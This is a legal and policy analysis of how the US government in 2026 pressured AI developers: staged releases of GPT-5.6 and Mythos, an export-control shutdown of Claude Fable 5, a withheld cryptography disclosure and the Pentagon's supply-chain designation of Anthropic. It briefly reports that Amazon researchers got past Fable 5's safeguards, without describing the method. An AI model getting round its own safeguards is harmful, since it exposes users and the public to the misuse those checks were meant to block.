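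OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI also said that such thresholds cannot capture every possible use, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI's own reasons would matter in court, as Facebook's reasons for restricting Jill Hines's pages did in *Murthy*.

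CAISI continued testing the model into July, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source then told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, and OpenAI announced a public launch for that Thursday. A White House official objected to the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the June 2 executive order bars mandatory licensing, but that clause covers only the order's section on voluntary testing.

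### Applying the coercion factors

Courts weigh tone, authority, perceived threat and any mention of consequences. In the Mythos dispute, the reported tone was mild. The White House "opposed" the expansion, and nobody has reported what it said would happen if Anthropic went ahead. The White House had considerable authority, because the president had already cut the company off from federal business. There is little evidence of how Anthropic understood the objection, but it was suing the government at the time, so it was evidently willing to fight over something important enough.

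The published reports describe simultaneous discussions about the draft executive action and the expansion, but they don't describe any official linking the two. The draft would matter most if an official had done so. For example, if someone at the White House had said that Anthropic could speed up the draft by dropping the 70 organisations, the exchange would resemble the NRA's account of the Lloyd's meeting.

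The evidence on GPT-5.6 is somewhat stronger. By every account officials "asked", but Lutnick's department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 12 days before he spoke to Altman. Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, so he apparently thought that refusing would delay it. He may have feared a similar directive, and he may also have thought that officials who had tested the model would be less likely to object later, which is an ordinary reason to cooperate. His word "approving" is harder to reconcile with voluntary cooperation, because a chief executive who believes that officials approve his customers probably doesn't feel free to ignore them.

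No account describes a threat. One source told Axios that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". The source may have been describing a general policy or hinting that OpenAI had little choice.

### Voluntary cooperation or an informal licence

Those who see the June episode as cooperation can point to its timing. According to the Axios source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't have started the talks. OpenAI also criticised the arrangement in its announcement, which it might not have done if it had been badly frightened. It wanted officials to develop a predictable process for later models, and a short delay was a small concession for helping to shape one.

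This account doesn't say when officials first asked for a restricted list of customers. Talks that began voluntarily in May could have felt less voluntary after June 12. The White House's July statement that no permission was necessary doesn't settle whether OpenAI felt free to refuse, because it came after the company had complied. A disclaimer of the kind David Greene recommends is most useful before a company decides whether to comply. The July statement may be more useful to the next developer, who can quote it when declining a similar request.

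Critics saw the beginnings of a licensing system. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company can't show that officials treated it worse than a rival. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* quotes John Coleman of FIRE, who called the administration's moves a "power grab" over an expressive technology.

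The critics can make their case without showing that anyone issued a licence. Rhode Island's commission had no power to ban books, but its lists still led sellers to remove them from the shelves. If developers believe that launching without approval will bring an export directive, they will wait for approval whatever the White House calls it. Reporting from December would considerably strengthen this argument if accurate. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared its scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say how he knew, and he thought the government's handling of the encryption findings was smart.

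The case has a serious weakness if it rests entirely on what happened to Anthropic. Every company in an industry notices when a regulator acts against one of them. If that alone turned the regulator's next request into a threat, an agency that had just enforced the law could hardly ask anyone for anything. A court would want evidence connecting the request to the export power, and the best candidate so far is Lutnick's conversation with Altman. That conversation makes the licensing account plausible, perhaps enough for a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss under *Vullo*, but it doesn't prove coercion.

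Even a proven threat might not violate the First Amendment. Officials would say they were worried about a model's ability to break into computers, and the reported reasons support that claim. A plaintiff would have to show that the restriction limited protected speech, for instance by cutting off lawful users' access to information, and that officials were targeting speech. That would be much easier to show if officials had chosen customers by their opinions. Without such facts, the plaintiff's better argument may be that no statute allowed the government to demand a staged release.

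A plaintiff could also argue, without alleging a threat, that officials controlled the decision. A government veto over each customer would come close to meeting the Fifth Circuit's test of "active, meaningful control", but officials' comments on a customer list that OpenAI drew up itself probably would not. The plaintiff would have more trouble under the Ninth Circuit's narrower test.

### Evidence that would settle the question

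Most of the useful evidence on GPT-5.6 would be in emails, call notes and internal memos from June. The table shows what conclusions some of it could support.

| Evidence | Would suggest cooperation | Would suggest coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' messages | They explained the risk and asked what OpenAI could do | They mentioned the Fable 5 directive or other penalties |
| What officials said about refusal | OpenAI could launch when it liked | They avoided the question, or hinted at export controls |
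| OpenAI's internal discussions | Its safety staff already wanted a staged release | Its lawyers were preparing for a directive if it refused |
| Timing | The two sides agreed on a limited preview before June 12 | Officials first asked for one after June 12 |
| The list of customers | OpenAI admitted some despite official doubts | Officials struck off names, especially for reasons unrelated to security |

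Accounts written in June should carry more weight than later ones. After a model is released, company executives have reason to describe the process as friendly, and officials have reason to deny that they were licensing anything. A memo of the call with Lutnick would be stronger evidence than either side's later account. For Mythos, investigators would also want to know whether the people drafting the executive action were the ones who objected to the expansion, and whether Anthropic offered the NSA guaranteed capacity.

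### The December cryptography disclosure

The third contact concerned what companies might research and publish. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers.

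Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. Since then they had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or made clear whether the flaws weaken or break them. Without those details, rumours spread that banking encryption had been broken.

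No public account establishes that officials told the companies to keep quiet. The companies described withholding the methods as their own decision, and security researchers ordinarily hold back details of an unrepaired flaw. "Consultation" could mean that an official asked for silence, that a company asked for advice, or that they passed a draft back and forth.

Several outlets did report a different request, to stop the research. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and that the administration then asked the companies to pause. He was unsure whether all three did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said all three had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic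 had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

A pause in research differs from a ban on speaking. Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption, on November 30, well after its pause had reportedly begun. So if officials did ask for silence, the request probably didn't cover cryptography in general. The companies also argued in their December statement against restricting cryptography research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and the White House promoted the statement anyway.

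However, their statement is an incomplete account of what officials wanted because it omits the reported request to pause. The companies may have left out other requests too. Altman came closest to describing one in a podcast on December 6. Geo News quotes him as saying that "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". He seems to have accepted that officials would control who could see sensitive findings, but he did not say that they had forbidden OpenAI to publish any.

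The request to pause still affects speech indirectly. Officials could say they asked companies to stop running computations, which is conduct rather than speech. But a company that never does the research has no paper to publish, so readers lose more than they would from a delayed article. The First Amendment's protection is less clear for the research behind a paper than for the paper itself. The question may never arise if the pause is voluntary.

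The question of prior restraint could arise soon if the NSA turns its requests into rules. According to Geo News, the agency has shown companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. A duty to show the NSA a result would be a reporting rule. If the company also needed the agency's consent to publish, the rule would look like a prior restraint and revive the argument Daniel Bernstein began in the 1990s over export licences for encryption code. One source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work so that they could no longer read it themselves.

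Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force, issued his own statement on December 5. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that he called it critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", a set of voluntary promises they had signed in September. He named no penalty, but when an official treats a voluntary promise as an obligation, it is harder for a company to know whether it may still refuse.

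### Why companies rarely sue

The companies in these disputes had more to gain from officials than from a judge. Anthropic wanted its federal business back. OpenAI wanted to release a model within weeks, whereas the *Missouri* case took almost four years. Even a quick lawsuit over GPT-5.6 could have outlasted the preview, leaving nothing for an injunction to stop. A developer that sues also has to hand over its own messages and keep dealing with the same agencies about its next model while a more cooperative rival launches.

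Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's designation, but that measure was formal and public and had no end date, and the company was already losing government work. An informal request usually does a company less harm, as was the case for the radio stations that dropped a few songs in 1971. A company may even come to like the arrangement if official approval reassures its customers or delays smaller competitors.

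Outsiders bear most of the losses from such a request. A security firm that was ready to use GPT-5.6 in June but wasn't among the first 20 partners lost several weeks of work. If the White House's objection kept out the 70 organisations on Anthropic's list, they would be in a stronger position because Anthropic had already chosen them. Readers of cryptography papers can't easily show which result they would otherwise have seen.

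Customers and users therefore have the most reason to bring a claim, and OpenAI's public acknowledgement that it acted at the government's request would help them show who caused their loss. They would still need to know what officials told OpenAI about refusing the request. OpenAI and the government hold those messages, and both have described their dealings as cooperation.

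## The Fable 5 directive and other powers to order a company to act

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Unlike the government's requests about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, this was a legal order that a judge could examine. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

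### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, after testing Fable 5 with the government. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

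In the calls that followed, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had told it of a national security threat before then.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included some of those best able to repair the safeguards.

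### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's account on Saturday. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that "Dario refused", and that the administration then "reluctantly" issued the export control. New Kerala (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" but now said a bypass of its safeguards was not serious. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort.

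Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not think this justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company did not say whether Amodei had refused a request to fix the problem.

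The two accounts are partly compatible. In both, officials raised a bypass and Anthropic thought it too minor to justify withdrawing the model. Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but withdrawal may have been the only practical option on June 12, because Anthropic did not announce its improved classifier until June 30.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, relatively weak model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity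 executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the controls.

These results are good evidence that Amazon's report revealed no unusual hacking ability, but they don't show how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code.

The government has published no competing test. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, but Semafor could not learn what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, according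 to S&P Global (2026). If such an evaluation exists, it would be the most useful document in the dispute, especially if CAISI wrote it before the letter went out.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls remained in place for everyone else. Lutnick lifted them on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

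Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the White House's July statement about GPT-5.6 that developers need no permission to release a model.

In his June 30 letter, he also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments on security and cooperation. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the shutdown, but its criticism is sound. This open-ended power also matters for later requests, because an official who calls Anthropic about its next model need not mention export controls for the company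 to think of them. Under *Vullo*, a court would consider that history.

### The legal basis for the letter

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to regulate exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter was lawful only if the act covered the models, foreign access to them counted as an export, and the Commerce Department had a ground for requiring a licence and followed the right procedure.

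The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a product. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Lutnick went further and controlled the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a first and adds that Lutnick did not identify any product whose development or use required the models.

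He imposed the licence requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The models' hacking abilities made that risk plausible. However, he required a licence for all foreign nationals, including Canadian programmers and British government testers. The government could defend this broad requirement by arguing that Anthropic did not know who was behind each account and that a spy would lie about his nationality. This argument is reasonable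 for anonymous customers but weak for Anthropic's own employees, whom the company could identify.

He also relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress expressly allowed the department to impose these controls by informing a person that a licence is required. But it also set up a process for identifying such technologies that involves several agencies and public comment. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the required process and whether he had first sought a voluntary fix (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

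Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. The second claim is more convincing for section 744.22 than for the emerging-technology power, because Congress wrote the latter with the identification process in mind.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Exporting usually means sending something out of the country, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. For example, if an American engineer in California shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague there, the law treats this as an export to India.

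When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and the customer receives only an answer. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating a model's answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

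Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. But the Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a machine runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

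In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a more promising theory, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign customer information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would plainly have sent that information abroad. This argument could justify controls on such answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which the two sides disputed.

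The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could defend itself under an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Fable 5 had an enormous number of users, but Anthropic had never published the weights, so a judge could decide that it had disseminated the model's answers and not the software.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Critics of the letter reasonably ask why Congress would need the bill if BIS already had that power. But the bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators often write bills to settle doubtful points of law.

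Commerce could restrict some remote use by controlling chips instead of models. For example, it could require a licence for chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Chips are physical goods, which export law plainly covers, so Commerce would not have to settle whether typing a question into a chatbot causes an export.

Commerce's authority looks strong over foreign access to the weights, plausible over particular dangerous answers, and weak over all foreign use of a model. Anthropic might have argued that the letter did not apply to ordinary customers. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the covered transactions as sending, taking, retransferring or releasing "the model". But a company facing a 90-minute deadline and possible prosecution has little reason to try that argument.

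### Why a wrong reading of the law might survive in court

People who challenge a federal regulation usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's powers or skip a required procedure. Congress exempted export controls from most of that act, including its chapter on judicial review (*Administrative procedure*, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, 2024). A challenger can still make constitutional claims or argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers.

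Judges read the second kind of claim very narrowly. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a Chinese spinning company challenged its place on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what foreign firms can receive from the United States. Commerce had listed the company for using forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denied. The appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to grant an injunction because the company was unlikely to show a clear violation of the statute. The Supreme Court also read such claims narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring a challenger to point to a specific statutory prohibition.

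So a judge who thought Commerce had misread the word "export" might still uphold the letter. The old advisory opinions would help a challenger less than they seem to, because they record the department's earlier view and not a limit set by Congress. A challenger would do better to cite the 2018 act's definition of an export, which refers to sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside it.

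Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company whose software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the export control act and the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. No court decided whether the letter was lawful.

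The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking away property without due process, and Congress can't remove that limit by exempting an agency from review. Due process normally means notice and a chance to respond, though in an emergency officials may act first and hear the company soon afterwards. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the order concerned national security.

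Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* to demand the evidence in writing. The government would probably have answered that nobody has a vested right to export, and that the daily meetings gave the company a fair hearing. The export argument is weaker where an order also destroys domestic business. A judge might accept the argument about the meetings if officials had explained their evidence there. Urgency could excuse a vague letter on Friday night, but it is a poor reason to withhold unclassified evidence two weeks later.

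### Orders that stop speech before it happens

A company has a much stronger case against an order that stops speech in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. He believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he did not think the government had met that standard.

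The government had more success in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), which concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article without access to classified documents, but Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the technical parts. He relied on a statute that specifically allowed injunctions against revealing nuclear weapons data, and he feared that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The restraint lasted only six months, until a newspaper published similar material.

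Warren's decision is the best precedent for officials who want to suppress dangerous technical information, but it is one trial judge's ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it. The case also shows that a restraint achieves little once the information is available elsewhere. An agency would face the same difficulty if it wanted to stop one model from giving answers that weaker models also give.

There are arguments on both sides of whether the Fable 5 letter was a prior restraint. Against that view, Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to publish anything about the dispute, and the company criticised him the same evening. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Americans lost access because of Anthropic's technical limits. In favour of it, officials were worried about information that the model might give its users, which makes the letter look more like a restriction on speech than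 like closing a bookshop because of prostitution there. Officials must also have known, or quickly learned, that Americans would lose access.

If courts treated the model's answers as speech, the lack of procedural safeguards would be a serious problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove its case there. Export licensing has no comparable safeguards. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government needed a court order to stop newspapers from publishing, and the Supreme Court ruled 15 days after the first restraining order. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days without any judge considering them.

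### Sanctions and production orders

Officials could have considered two other statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In some ways it suits remote access better than export law does, because the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. But the president would have to link the emergency to a foreign threat, which is difficult if the only known problem is a flaw that an American company found in an American model.

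IEEPA also contains an exemption for "informational materials", often called the Berman Amendment. Congress passed it in 1988 and widened it in 1994 so that presidents could not use sanctions to stop trade in books, films, news and similar works in any format. It does not cover some material that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism.

In September 2020 Judge Carl Nichols relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok, hours before the ban was due to start. TikTok had several weeks' warning, so a court could hear the case in time.

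An AI developer could argue, as Legion did in its complaint, that its model's answers fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The government has a fairly good counterargument because the Treasury reads the exemption to cover existing works, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. A judge might still doubt that Congress meant to protect a printed manual but not the same explanation written on request. The exemption limits only orders under IEEPA, however, and Commerce avoided it by using a different statute.

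The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, does almost the opposite. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. When officials worried in April that Anthropic's expansion would slow the NSA's use of Mythos, a priority order for computing capacity could have addressed this more directly than opposing 70 new customers. The act also lets the government demand information from industry, and in 2023 President Biden used it to require reports from developers of the most powerful models.

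An official could try to stretch the allocation power into an order to stop serving a model by arguing that the country needed the computers or engineers for something else. That might work if the government really needed them, for instance to repair systems that a model had damaged, but it would look like a pretext if the aim was only to switch the model off. Many of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

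| Power | What it does best in a model incident | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Stops transfers of weights or controlled information to foreigners, at once | Doubtful authority over ordinary remote use |
| IEEPA order | Blocks dealings with named foreign attackers or their backers | Needs a foreign threat; exempts informational materials |
| Defense Production Act order | Secures computing capacity, services or information | Designed to direct production, not to stop it |

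None of these statutes clearly empowers an official to order an American developer to suspend a domestic model because it is dangerous. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, but Congress has not enacted such a power.

### The advantages and costs of a formal order

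Lutnick's letter had one clear advantage over the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. He signed it and cited his legal authority, so lawyers and members of Congress could check his reasoning. They could do so only because the letter leaked and Bloomberg published it on June 16. Is-informed letters are normally private, and a secret one gives the public hardly more to examine than a telephone call. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the government increasingly makes policy by writing to individual companies.

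The recipient of an order can at least show a judge what it must do and who requires it. But Anthropic could not have obtained a ruling within 90 minutes. It might have obtained a temporary restraining order over the following days, but it chose to comply and negotiate, and Legion did not sue until day 11. A dated order with written evidence and a short expiry would have been easier to review. To extend it, Commerce would have had to explain what had changed.

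Disobeying an order is also riskier for a company than ignoring an informal request. An executive who ignores a request has usually broken no law, while wilful violations of the export control act carry up to 20 years in prison. Companies will therefore obey even an order they think is unlawful. Such power is useful when a model is attacking hospitals, since officials can't wait for agreement. It is harder to justify when the evidence is one disputed report and the order covers every use of the model.

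The letter has also made later requests more forceful. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the process in the president's June order, and that the industry now understood this. The president had described that process as voluntary. A future plaintiff could cite Kessler's testimony as a public statement of what may happen to a company that declines to take part, made by the head of the bureau that can impose the penalty.

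## What a company risks by refusing, and who can sue

A request is voluntary only if the company can safely refuse it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Department of War, and within a day the president had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The dispute was about a contract, not a model incident, but it is the best evidence so far of what can happen to an AI developer that refuses the government. Two courts examined the government's response and disagreed about whether it had punished the company for its speech.

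### When punishment counts as retaliation

A plaintiff who claims First Amendment retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a sufficiently serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials can nearly always offer another reason. In the Ninth Circuit, if the plaintiff shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

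In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost his county contract because he criticised the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment also protects independent contractors from such retaliation, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer.

A coercion claim under *Vullo* depends on whether officials used a threat to suppress speech, while a retaliation claim depends on why they imposed the punishment. A developer punished for refusing to block its users' lawful questions might bring both claims. Neither claim fits a developer that refuses to disconnect a model that is attacking a hospital, unless officials punish the developer for something it said.

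### The contract terms and the February 27 directives

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to make the model available "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not see how the department used Claude or stop a forbidden use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

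On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

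Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every agency to stop using its technology, though some agencies had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

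The formal designations followed on March 3, under two statutes with different definitions and different routes to court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
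| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, directly |
| Ruling | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld, 2–1, on September 25 |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Before any court intervened, more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

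### Judge Lin's findings on motive

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, including both February directives. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation.

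Lin found evidence of motive in what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael dated it March 2, three days after the president and Hegseth announced the punishment. He wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted he would have written this to a company he considered a potential saboteur.

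The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Second, the government had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the terms would not have removed the supposed danger. Her first reason is stronger, because officials could answer the second by saying that the refusal made them distrust the company.

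The measures also went far beyond ending a contract. They included a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded no statute authorised. Lin thought the ban was an attempt to make a public example of the company. She concluded that the government had used its power to regulate and punish, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient rules that apply when the government is a customer.

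### The security argument

Michael said he distrusted Anthropic because it had refused to allow all lawful uses and because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. He feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. Lawfare reported from the hearing before Lin that the government also worried about hidden guardrails that would impose the company's private morality.

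Anthropic submitted undisputed testimony that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the department had deployed it, which contradicted the government's fear of a shutdown mid-operation. The government then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. She also thought that officials had no special reason to fear Anthropic, since many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update.

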